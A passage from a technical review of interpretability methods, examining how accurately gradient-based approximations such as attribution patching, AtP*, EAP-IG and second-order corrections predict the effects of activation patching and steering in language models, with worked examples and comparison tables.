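The Jacobians in the CT network changed little from one region to the next, but this is not true of every network. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found that in plain feedforward networks with random initial weights, the correlation between gradients at different inputs falls exponentially with depth. When such a network is deep, its gradient along a line of inputs looks like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

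Such a network resembles the function whose slope switches between 0 and 2. Its output is continuous and may follow a simple trend, but the gradient at one point is a poor guide to that trend. This may explain the fluctuations that Smilkov and colleagues saw in a trained image network, and it is a reason to average gradients, as SmoothGrad does.

Balduzzi and colleagues found that the correlation falls far more slowly in networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Transformers use skip connections throughout, so the result is less worrying for language models than for plain deep networks. However, it describes untrained networks, so it cannot replace measurements of trained ones.

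### Plateaus in the residual stream

Language models with smooth units have no strictly linear regions, so researchers instead track how the output changes along a path. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last token after the first layer, which gave two activations, A and B, for each pair. They ran the rest of the model on A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1 and measured how far the final activation moved from its value at α = 0.

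When the two prompts were similar, such as sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance grew almost steadily. When one prompt ended in "very" and the other in "in", and so had different likely continuations, the output barely changed at first, then changed sharply, then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions, while others call them plateaus.

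They repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jump became sharper as model size increased from half a billion to 7 billion weights, and also with more training. In untrained models the curves were almost straight, so training made these models less linear along such paths. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma did not. Results for similar and dissimilar prompts differed less in the larger Qwen2 models than in the smallest one.

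Stable regions are far larger than linear regions. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of a small Qwen2 model changed sign along a path that crossed a single boundary between stable regions. As in the CT network, most of these sign changes made little difference to the output.

A gradient taken on a plateau correctly predicts that small steps will barely change the output, but it contains almost no information about the jump. To see how quickly that information disappears, let the output along the path be 1/(1 + e^(−k(α − 1/2))), where a larger k makes the jump sharper.

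| k | First-order estimate from α = 0 to α = 1 | True change | True change divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.99 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.0009 | 1.00 | 1,100 |

Adding the second derivative at α = 0 raises the last estimate only to 0.01. Janiak and colleagues found that the jumps sharpen as models grow, so if real jumps have roughly this shape, gradients at the original activation will miss more of the effect in larger models. Integrated Gradients would capture the jump only if some of its sample points fell within it.

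### How wide the plateaus are, and where they come from

In *Interim research report* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel rotated an early activation in GPT-2 small in random directions, without changing its length, and measured how much the predicted probabilities of the next token changed. The probabilities hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40°, so the plateau extended about 0.68 times the activation's length from the original activation.

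Part of this flatness comes from the measure they used, the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. It has its minimum at the starting point, so its gradient there is zero for any smooth model. Better evidence for a real plateau is that it was missing when Heimersheim and Mendel started from random vectors instead of the model's own activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that it is also missing around artificial activations assembled from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into parts. Linearity measured at artificial activations may therefore not carry over to real ones.

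Heimersheim and Mendel suspected that the model corrects small errors in its activations, but acknowledged that the explanation could be trivial. They also reported that rotating towards another real activation had an effect sooner than rotating in a random direction. According to a later note on the post, this second result is somewhat less certain. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) had introduced a better set of random directions for comparison, and the choice of directions may explain much of the difference.

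*Activation plateaus*, a report from a 2025 research fellowship, traces the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLP layers, which resemble a plain network. When the experiment held the output of every MLP layer at its average over the path, the plateaus disappeared. Holding the attention outputs fixed in the same way had little effect, and a version of the model without LayerNorm had almost the same plateaus. The size of the MLP Jacobians also rose sharply at the jump, so the differential on a plateau is a poor substitute for the differential at its boundary.

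This is somewhat surprising, because a saturated softmax could produce the same shape. But the prompts differed only in their last token, so the keys and values of all earlier tokens stayed fixed. Attention might contribute more if the prompts differed earlier.

### Random directions and sensitive ones

Some measurements are more favourable to linear estimates. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, moved the hidden states of several language models in random directions and measured the change in the loss on the correct next token. The gradient alone predicted this change about as well as the gradient plus an approximate curvature term, and much better than the curvature term alone.

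The same steps in the same model can look nearly linear or entirely nonlinear, depending on the quantity being predicted. When they instead measured the KL divergence from the model's original prediction, the first-order estimate was zero by construction, and the curvature term became a good predictor at moderate step lengths.

The random choice of directions also matters. Mudarisov and colleagues found that, for steps of equal length, the most sensitive directions changed the output by orders of magnitude more than the insensitive ones. The sensitive directions were few, and the gap usually widened towards the later layers. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries, a random step has on average only 1.3% of its squared length in any ten chosen directions. A random step can therefore stay within the range where the gradient predicts the change in output well, even when a step of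 the same length chosen for its large effect would leave that range.

### Corrupted inputs

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) measured linearisation error along a naturally arising direction, from the activation on a clean prompt to the activation on a damaged version of it. They tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion weights on science, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. To damage the prompts, they deleted words, replaced them with words such as "the" and "of", inserted irrelevant sentences or scrambled the letters within words (one question began "George wnats to wram his hndas quickly"). They left the answer choices intact. Garg and Beck call an example repaired if the model still answers correctly, and failed if it does not.

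At a given layer, let e be the difference between the damaged and the clean activation at the last token, and let g be the function that turns this activation into the logit of the answer token. They added αe to the clean activation, with α equal to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and compared

- the true change, g(clean + αe) − g(clean)
- the first-order estimate, α∇g · e

At α = 1 the true change is what activation patching measures when it replaces the residual stream at one position.

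At a quarter of the full step (α = 0.25), the estimate was close to the true change for both repaired and failed examples. At the full step (α = 1), the errors were much larger, especially for failed examples. Errors on failed examples were about twice those on repaired examples at α = 0.25 and about four times at α = 1. The paper also reports a ratio of 6 to 8 for the final layer, so the gap depends on which layers are included.

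Garg and Beck take the growing ratio as a sign of curvature, arguing that if failed examples only involved larger steps, the error would be multiplied by the same factor at every α. The growth does point to nonlinearity, but second-order curvature alone can't explain it. If both groups had purely quadratic errors, each would grow 16-fold between α = 0.25 and α = 1, and their ratio would stay the same. For the ratio to double, one error has to grow 32-fold while the other grows 16-fold. Terms beyond the second order must therefore contribute, as they would if failed examples reached the edge of a plateau and repaired ones stayed on it.

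Larger steps could also explain more than Garg and Beck allow. Suppose failed examples follow the same curve as repaired ones but go 1.4 times as far. Their error would be about twice as large where error grows with the square of the distance, and about four times as large where it grows with the fourth power. Comparing groups by outcome is also difficult because failed examples are the ones in which the answer changed, so their logits probably moved more, and a larger change allows a larger absolute error. Dividing each error by the true change would give a fairer comparison.

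An experiment by Garg and Beck partly addresses the point about step size. They trained a small attention-only transformer to continue arithmetic sequences, then trained it further on sequences with numbers missing. After the further training, it could get half the answers right with 90% of the numbers corrupted, up from 40%. Its linearisation error also fell, even when divided by the size of the step. Further training therefore changed how linear the network was, as did the penalty that Lee and colleagues used. The experiment does not establish whether greater linearity made the model more robust.

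### Disagreements between layers and models

Garg and Beck found almost no difference in error between repaired and failed examples at the first layer. The error grew with depth in both groups, but faster in the failed one. *Activation plateaus* reports the opposite trend, with sharper jumps when the path starts in an earlier layer. Janiak and colleagues likewise found smoother curves after the seventh layer of a Qwen2 model than after the first.

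This could be because the prompts differ at different positions in the two sets of experiments. In the plateau experiments, the prompts differ at the last token, so the step at that position is large from the start. In Garg and Beck's prompts, the damaged words come earlier and the last token is the same, so its activation may hardly differ in the first layers, before attention has brought in information from the damaged words. A small step would then produce a small error, even if the function were strongly curved. A fair comparison of layers would need steps of equal length relative to the activation.

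The results for different models are also hard to reconcile. Gemma was the exception in the work of Janiak and colleagues, but the newer Gemma 4 behaved like the other models in Garg and Beck's tests. Its errors rose about nine times as steeply in failed examples as in repaired ones, compared with three to five times in the other three models for which they give these slopes. The slopes for failed examples also didn't increase with size, since they were about 0.22 in the models with 7 and 8 billion weights and 0.19 in those with 31 and 32 billion. That doesn't refute the finding that jumps sharpen in larger models, because the four models belong to different families and their logits may have different scales.

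### Step sizes in patching and steering

Garg and Beck found that linear estimates were good a quarter of the way from one activation to the other. But patching a whole residual-stream activation covers the full distance, and between unrelated prompts the path usually crosses a sharp jump. Patching one attention head or neuron normally moves the stream much less.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses that vector's length as a fraction of the activation's length and tests fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The other experiments can be put on roughly the same scale. In Garg and Beck's ten-layer arithmetic model, the cosine similarity between clean and damaged activations in the final layer was about 0.95 for repaired examples and 0.40 for failed ones. Two vectors of equal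 length with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) times that length apart.

| Step | Length relative to the activation | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the way, repaired example | 0.08 | Linear estimate close |
| Quarter of the way, failed example | 0.27 | Linear estimate close |
| Whole way, repaired example | 0.32 | Error still fairly small |
| 40° rotation in GPT-2 small | 0.68 | Probabilities begin to change noticeably |
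| Whole way, failed example | 1.10 | Error several times larger |
| Steering vectors | 0 to 1 | Depends on the strength chosen |

The comparison is rough because the models and layers differ, but it suggests that linear estimates can work for steps up to about 0.3 of the activation's length. Only the weakest settings in the steering experiments fall within that range. The GPT-2 small experiment rotated activations in a random direction, whereas researchers choose steering vectors for their effect, so steering may well leave a plateau sooner.

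Behaviour also responds nonlinearly to steering. If the response were linear, doubling the steering strength would double the effect. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), most steered traits grew stronger at first, peaked at low to moderate steering strengths and then weakened, while the coherence of the text fell throughout. Automated evaluators scored whole answers in that study, so some of the nonlinearity may come from the scoring or from generating text over many tokens, rather than from the function that maps one activation to the next logits. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people still choose the strength by trial and error, since weak steering changes little and strong steering degrades the output.

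The best steering direction can also vary. *Curveball Steering* (2026) divided a model's activations into clusters and computed a steering vector for each. These vectors pointed in substantially different directions from the single vector computed for the whole dataset. They come from differences between groups of activations, not from Jacobians, so they don't measure the differential directly. But they suggest that a direction that works around one activation may not work equally well around another.

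## Gradient estimates compared with real interventions

Activation patching tests a first-order estimate directly, because it measures the true effect of a step that researchers actually take.

Patching each of the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on 50 pairs of prompts takes 7,200 runs, while attribution patching takes 100 ordinary runs and 50 backward passes. Kramár and colleagues therefore use attribution patching to rank all components by estimated effect, then patch only those at the top of the list, which they call verification. This step exposes components whose estimates are much too high, but it misses those whose estimates are so low that they never reach the top of the list.

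### From attribution patching to AtP\*

Nanda's original method scores components, while edge attribution patching, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, scores the connections between them. A later component reads the sum of what earlier components have written to the residual stream, so one can test a connection by giving only that later component the changed output of one earlier component. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect on the metric by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient of the metric with respect to the later component's input. Zhang and Wang count 32,491 such edges in GPT-2 small. Scoring all of them on 100 examples took 1.6 seconds on one GPU, whereas exact patching would need one run per edge for each example.

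Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching misses and found two common causes.

One case is saturated attention, where the gradient with respect to a head's queries and keys is close to zero even if the patch would move the attention elsewhere. The proposed fix is to recompute the softmax with the patched query or key, which gives the true change in the attention weights, and to use the gradient as a linear approximation only for what comes after the softmax. In the earlier example of a head whose attention weight is sigmoid(4a), the gradient at a = 2 predicted a change of −0.0027 for a patch to a = 0. Recomputing the weight gives the correct value, −0.50. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

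The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To address this, they propose GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and recomputes the estimate each time. It then adds up the absolute values of the L estimates for an L-layer model and divides by L − 1, because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and the other ten estimates stay at 0.01. The result is 1.10/11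 = 0.10. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the component does move up the ranking. GradDrop requires one backward pass per layer.

AtP\* combines the two fixes. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, counting how many runs each method needs to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, including patching components in random order and patching them in groups, and AtP\* usually did better than plain attribution patching. In the 12-billion model, on a prompt about cities and countries, most of the improvement for attention came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop recovered the largest neurons that plain attribution patching had missed. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation.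 GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, since cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

These results favour the gradient, and they held up fairly well on two unrelated passages of text, where a patch changes much more than one fact. But they concern how components are ranked, and a method can rank the right components at the top yet badly misestimate the size of their effects. AtP\* can also miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues add a check that patches random subsets of the remaining components and puts a statistical upper limit on the largest missed effect.

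### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang measured the errors in models with up to 9 billion weights. On each prompt, they took the five components with the largest measured effects, averaged the absolute errors of the gradient estimates for those components, and divided by the range of the measured effects. One task, indirect object identification, asks the model to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another, Greater-Than, asks for a plausible end year for a war, and a third, the factual task, asks for the next word of a factual statement.

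| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
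| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The lowest error may be unreliable because the Greater-Than patch replaces a two-digit number that must be a single token, and Zhang and Wang note that Gemma splits such numbers into several tokens. Without that row, the lowest error in their comparison is 14.8%.

The estimates are much more accurate for the typical component than for the top five. Over all attention heads in Pythia-410M, the median relative error was 4.1%, and in three other models it was between 5% and 7%. The two measures have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the estimates are good for most heads and poor for the few with the largest effects, which are usually the ones a researcher cares about.

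The error also depends on the kind of component patched. Median errors were 4% to 6% for neurons patched after their activation function, 33% to 35% for neurons patched before it, and 42% to 45% for whole residual-stream vectors. This agrees with Nanda's original report that the estimate is bad for large activations.

### Adding the second derivative

Zhang and Wang compute the leading part of the error, ½δᵀHδ, without writing out the Hessian H. They take the dot product of the gradient and the step δ, then differentiate it to get the vector Hδ. Half the dot product of Hδ and δ gives the leading part of the error. This takes about three times as long as plain attribution patching.

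If the step is long, one correction can overshoot. Take the metric sigmoid(4a) again and patch a from −0.5 to 1. The true change is 0.86 and the first-order estimate is 0.63. The curve bends upwards at the start, so the second-order term adds 1.44 and gives 2.07, which is much worse than no correction. The curve bends downwards later on, but the second derivative at −0.5 contains no trace of that. The remedy is to divide the step into K equal parts and take a new gradient and a new second derivative at the start of each:

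estimate = Σₖ [gₖ·δ/K + δᵀHₖδ/(2K²)]

With five parts, the estimate in the example is 0.88. With K parts, the bound on the remaining error falls from L₃|δ|³/6 to L₃|δ|³/(6K²), where L₃ bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the path.

Zhang and Wang think this happened to Pythia-410M on the indirect object task. One second-order step raised the error from 22% to 47%, but five steps lowered it to 18%. The other thirteen model-task pairs in their comparison improved with a single step.

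The remaining 18% is harder to explain. Averaging the gradient along the path from one activation to the other, as Integrated Gradients does, should give the exact effect of a patch if the points are close enough together. Yet on this task the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. On the factual task in the same model, 10 points left an error of 64%. Curvature is an unlikely cause of an error that does not shrink as points are added, unless the path contains jumps so sharp that 35 points miss them. Some of the error may come from how the comparison was set up, so the 69% figure for attribution patching may overstate the linearisation error.

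A poor gradient estimate can make an important attention head look unimportant. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 (counting from 0) is a known part of the circuit for the indirect object task. Its measured effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads, but its gradient estimate is 0.174, which ranks it 27th, too low for most lists of important heads. One second-order step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads, so the ranking as a whole was less wrong than this case suggests.

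### When to distrust an estimate

The reliability score, which divides the second-order term by the first-order estimate, is 1.32 for that head, above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend. They tested the threshold on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. It flagged 40% of them and caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, though the rate among all components works out at about 16%. The score separated good estimates from bad ones much better once they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest steps or effects. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, correcting only the components that scored above 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

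Zhang and Wang also conclude that the main source of error is the network downstream of the neuron, and that local fixes such as AtP\* are incomplete. They compared the second derivative of the whole network with respect to a neuron's input z with the second derivative f″(z) of the neuron's own activation function. The network's second derivative was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting estimates with ½f″(z)δ² produced errors above 750%.

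The comparison does not quite support this, at least for neurons. If m is the metric as a function of the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

second derivative of m(f(z)) = m′·f″(z) + m″·f′(z)²

The local contribution is m′·f″(z), not f″(z) alone. Suppose f(z) = z² and everything downstream just multiplies by 50. The network's curvature is 100 and f″ is 2, a ratio of 50, even though the downstream part is linear. If m′ varies from neuron to neuron, it can also destroy the correlation. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for neurons patched before the activation function and 4% for neurons patched after it, so most of the error for a typical neuron seems to arise in its own activation function. For attention heads, Zhang and Wang patch the output, after the softmax, so any error there must come from downstream.

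They also report that AtP\* reduced the error for attention heads by 34%, while their own correction reduced it by 77%. But they had to rebuild AtP\* from its description, and they describe both of its fixes differently from Kramár and colleagues, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method.

### Correcting the rest from a few exact measurements

Another approach keeps the derivatives unchanged and looks for patterns in the errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the errors of many components have the same sign within one prompt, and that a component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task. The errors are also concentrated in a few components. In one example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

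For a single prompt, their method works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient estimate for every component and sort the components into eight groups by its size.
2. Patch a small sample drawn equally from all eight groups, and record the error of each estimate.
3. Add the median of these errors to every estimate that has not been checked.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on patching the components with the largest estimates.

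The median suits this purpose because it minimises the total absolute error on the sample and a few extreme values barely affect it. It did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task. The sample has to be representative, because when Zhang and colleagues instead took the median from the components with the largest estimates, the total error rose in eight of the nine combinations.

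The method was compared with using the same computing time to patch more of the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements in a layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the correction lowered the average error by 17%, 20% and 26% on three tasks. The reductions were 11% to 24% in a model with 14 billion weights and 14% to 18% in one with 32 billion. After correction, the summed error in Gemma-2-9B was about 1% of the summed effects.

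How much time the correction saves depends on the task. On the indirect object task, verification alone took 7.9 times as long as the correction to bring the error down to 1%. On subject–verb agreement, patching the 32 largest estimates was enough to reach that target, and the correction was slower. On factual completion, the error was still 1.2% when the correction stopped.

The gains can be larger for a component's average effect over many prompts. On factual completion, Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of some attention heads exactly on a few prompts, averaged the gradient estimates' errors, and added these averages to the gradient estimates for new prompts. This reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in two models, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. Using the original measurements alone to estimate the average effects would have given 6 to 15 times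 more error than the correction did. The gradient must therefore capture much of the variation between prompts, even where its error is fairly constant.

The correction does not reduce error in every case. For Qwen2.5-7B on the indirect object task, it raised the error of the average effects by 52%. This is probably because the method measures each head on prompts where the head's estimate is high, and the errors on those prompts may differ from the head's usual errors. On subject–verb agreement, the correction brought no clear gain. The method is also worthwhile only for long analyses, with a projected 500 to 2,700 prompts needed where the correction helps.

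### Patching the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, provide some of the most favourable evidence for first-order estimates. They replaced the entire residual-stream vector at one position with its value from another prompt. They began with the readout, the output of the last layer at the last token. Replacing it has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt, because the next-token scores depend only on the readout. In thirteen models with 124 million to 32 billion weights, the first-order estimate differed from the measured effect by a median of 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model.

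This is a mild test, because only the final normalisation and one matrix multiplication follow the readout. The metric was a difference between two logits, so the normalisation was the only nonlinear step. The result shows that the final normalisation is close to linear over realistic steps, even when the whole vector changes.

Gemma-2-9B was the exception. It passes each logit o through a soft cap, 30·tanh(o/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. The uncapped logits typically lay well into the flat part of this curve. On the same activations, the median distance from the measured effect was 6.1% with the cap and 3.3% without it. Tanyel and Ayvaz decided to treat this model separately only after seeing its results, but removing the cap is a fairly direct test of whether it was the cause.

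They also patched six smaller models at points followed by attention and MLP layers. In each model, the first-order estimate was a median of 1.01 to 1.03 times the measured effect. The estimate was too high by up to 5% to 10% in the middle layers.

These numbers seem to contradict the errors of 42% to 45% that Zhang and Wang found for residual-stream vectors. A median ratio near 1 can hide large errors in both directions, which may partly explain the discrepancy. The two papers also use the gradient differently. Ordinary attribution patching computes it at the starting activation and evaluates each prompt separately. Tanyel and Ayvaz compute it halfway between the two activations and average over many pairs of prompts, most of them used in both directions.

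The sigmoid example shows how much this changes. The true change between a = 0 and a = 2 is 0.50 in size.

| Estimate of the size of the change | Value |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the start, patching from 2 to 0 | 0.0027 |
| Gradient at the start, patching from 0 to 2 | 2.00 |
| Average of these two | 1.00 |
| Gradient at the midpoint, either direction | 0.14 |
| One third of the average plus two thirds of the midpoint value | 0.43 |

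The two starting-point estimates err in opposite directions, and their average is only twice as large as it should be. Averaging over both directions removes the second-order part of the error, since that part has opposite signs in the two directions. Averaging the two end slopes is the trapezoid rule for approximating an integral, and using the slope in the middle is the midpoint rule. For moderate steps, the midpoint rule has about half the error of the trapezoid rule, with the opposite sign. At the readout, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the two errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases, with a median ratio of −0.52. The last row of the table uses Simpson's rule, which combines the two rules so that their leading errors cancel.

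For averages at the readout, ordinary starting-point gradients used in both directions should therefore give errors roughly twice as large as those reported, but still small. For one prompt patched in one direction, errors don't cancel, so the larger errors that Zhang and Wang report are the better guide.

Gradient estimates also work well for very small components. Work on sparse feature circuits applies attribution patching to the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in an activation. Zhang and Wang checked about 2,500 features in each of layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 small and found a correlation of at least 0.9996 between the estimated and measured effects. Both layers are well into the network, and the earliest layer looks harder to estimate. The Hessian of the metric with respect to that layer's attention heads changed far faster along the patch, with a median L₃ of 0.065 against 0.001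 to 0.002 in the middle layers. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend.

### Paths and circuits

Averaging the gradient along the path for each head separately is accurate in principle but slow. Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take about 25 days on one GPU for one task in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 2 to 29 hours for a single second-order correction in models of this size. Researchers looking for circuits (small sets of components and connections that together produce a behaviour) usually choose a faster version called EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024. It moves all the activations, or the input embeddings, from one prompt to the other at the same time and averages the gradients along the way, so it needs only a handful of runs, however many components there are.

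This version estimates each variable's share of the joint effect, not the effect of patching that variable alone. In the earlier example of x² + xy, the separate patches changed the output by 5 and 1, but averaging the gradients along the joint path gave 5.5 and 1.5, because each variable receives half of the interaction between them. These shares add up to the joint effect of 7. Computing Hδ once for all components and reading off a correction for each, as Zhang and Wang describe for their fast version, gives the same shares in this example.

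Shares of a joint effect may suit circuit discovery, since a circuit consists of many components. MIB, a benchmark from 2025, tests this. It keeps only the highest-scoring edges, replaces the activations on all the others, and measures how well the model performs the task at different circuit sizes. CPR is the average share of the full model's performance that the circuit recovers (higher is better), and CMD is the average distance from the full model's performance (lower is better). Zhang and Wang ran the official test on six combinations of model and task.

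| Model and task | Edge attribution patching (CPR / CMD) | EAP-IG (CPR / CMD) | Five second-order steps (CPR / CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 1.19 / 0.035 | 1.83 / 0.032 | 2.24 / 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.27 / 0.041 | 1.64 / 0.019 | 1.76 / 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 / 0.086 | 1.15 / 0.070 | 1.33 / 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 1.28 / 0.045 | 3.29 / 0.054 | 2.15 / 0.054 |
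| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 / 0.071 | 1.58 / 0.078 | 1.97 / 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science questions | 1.43 / 0.037 | 1.60 / 0.043 | 1.94 / 0.017 |

EAP-IG recovered more performance (a higher CPR) than the plain gradient in all six cases, and five second-order steps did better than both methods on both scores in five of the six. So a better approximation usually leads to a better circuit. But a CPR above 1 means that the circuit outperforms the full model. This can happen because the selection leaves out edges that work against the right answer. For Gemma-2-2B on the indirect object task, EAP-IG reached a CPR of 3.29. If the aim is to explain what the model does, CMD is the more relevant score because it measures the distance from the model's own behaviour. EAP-IG had a worse CMD than the plain gradient in all three Gemma cases, including this one.

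### What an exact patch leaves open

Even a patch with no approximation error can mislead about components that work together. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, x and y, and both equal 1 on one prompt and 0 on another. On the first prompt, setting either activation to 0 changes nothing because the other is still 1, so neither looks important when patched alone. Setting both to 0 lowers the output by 1. In the opposite direction, starting from the second prompt, setting either activation to 1 restores the whole output, so each looks fully responsible. Kramár and colleagues treat both directions as valid definitions of a component's contribution. A gradient estimate that matched either one exactly would have the same limitation.

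Patching can also put a network in a state that no prompt would produce, because part of the state comes from one prompt and the rest from another. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, at two layers of Pythia-410M, patching only the adjective and verb positions in film reviews moved the output 120% to 122% as much as replacing the entire review.

The problem is sharper when a researcher patches one direction within an activation. Suppose the activation is (x, y), the output is x + y, and the two prompts differ only in x, by 1. Replacing the whole activation changes the output by 1. Replacing only the part that lies along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354) and changes the output by 1.207. This partial patch has a larger effect because it also changes y, which is the same on both prompts. The function is exactly linear, so linearisation error does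 not cause the difference.

Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have the desired effect when patched, routinely finds directions with larger effects than patching the whole state. At the readout, their effects were typically 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. Inside the six smaller models, the trained direction had a larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations, including thousands where whole-state patching had no clear effect in the expected direction. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state instead of to favour the right answer as strongly as possible. They recommend reporting the effect of the whole state alongside that of any learned part.

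## Linear maps that reproduce a network's output exactly

Patching tests whether a linear map predicts a change in a network's output. Some researchers instead look for a linear map that reproduces the output itself. The differential does this exactly in certain ReLU networks, and a modified Jacobian does in transformers. Reproducing the output at one input doesn't prove that a network is linear near that input, because it is a much weaker property than predicting the outputs at nearby inputs.

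### ReLU networks without biases

A layer's bias is the constant vector that it adds. Without biases, doubling the input of a ReLU network doubles every number inside it, because ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z) for any positive k. The whole network therefore satisfies f(kx) = kf(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k, at k = 1, gives

J(x)x = f(x)

where J(x) is the Jacobian at x. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove this and extend it to networks with biases by treating each bias as an extra input with its own gradient.

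The small ReLU network used earlier to illustrate linear regions has biases of −8 and −0.5. At (3, 1) its gradient is (1, 6), so the dot product of the gradient and the input is 3 + 6 = 9, while the output is 0.5. The two biases account for the difference, since 9 − 8 − 0.5 = 0.5. If we delete them, the gradient at (3, 1) stays the same and the output becomes 9, as the identity requires.

Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues used the identity to study networks that remove noise from images in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019). Each row of the Jacobian contains the weights the network uses to combine the noisy pixels into one clean pixel. As the noise increased, the networks averaged over larger areas. Removing the biases also let the networks handle noise levels outside their training range, which the ordinary networks could not.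 *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) describes such denoisers as "locally linear operators", which is accurate here because J(x) is the true differential and is constant throughout the linear region around x.

Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) recommends bias-free networks for measuring how much each gene contributes to a prediction. It contrasts these exact contributions with the approximate ones from methods such as Integrated Gradients. For a bias-free ReLU network, however, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same contributions, because the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. Both methods therefore have the weakness of assigning zero contribution to any gene whose input value is zero.

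### Freezing the nonlinear parts of a transformer

Transformers do not satisfy f(kx) = kf(x). RMSNorm, for example, gives the same output for x and 2x, so multiplying its Jacobian by x gives zero instead of its output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, avoids this problem by writing each operation as A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input, and holding A(x) constant at its current value when computing derivatives. This changes the model's Jacobian but not its output. Golden calls the new Jacobian the detached Jacobian.

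In a normalisation layer, the constant is the factor by which the layer divides. The frozen layer divides every step by this factor, whereas the true differential also removes any part of the step along x, since lengthening x does not affect the normalised vector. The two agree for small steps at right angles to x, but the frozen layer can be more accurate when x turns through a large angle. For example, if x changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), its length stays the same, so the old factor is still correct and the frozen estimate is exact. The differential gives the rise in the second entry but not the fall in the first.

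Activation functions such as GELU and Swish multiply their input by a gate, a number that is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to 1 for large positive ones. In Swish(x) = x·sigmoid(x), the gate is sigmoid(x), and Golden freezes it. Llama 3 models use SwiGLU, which multiplies Swish(Wx) by Zx, where W and Z are weight matrices. Golden freezes the whole Swish factor and differentiates only Zx.

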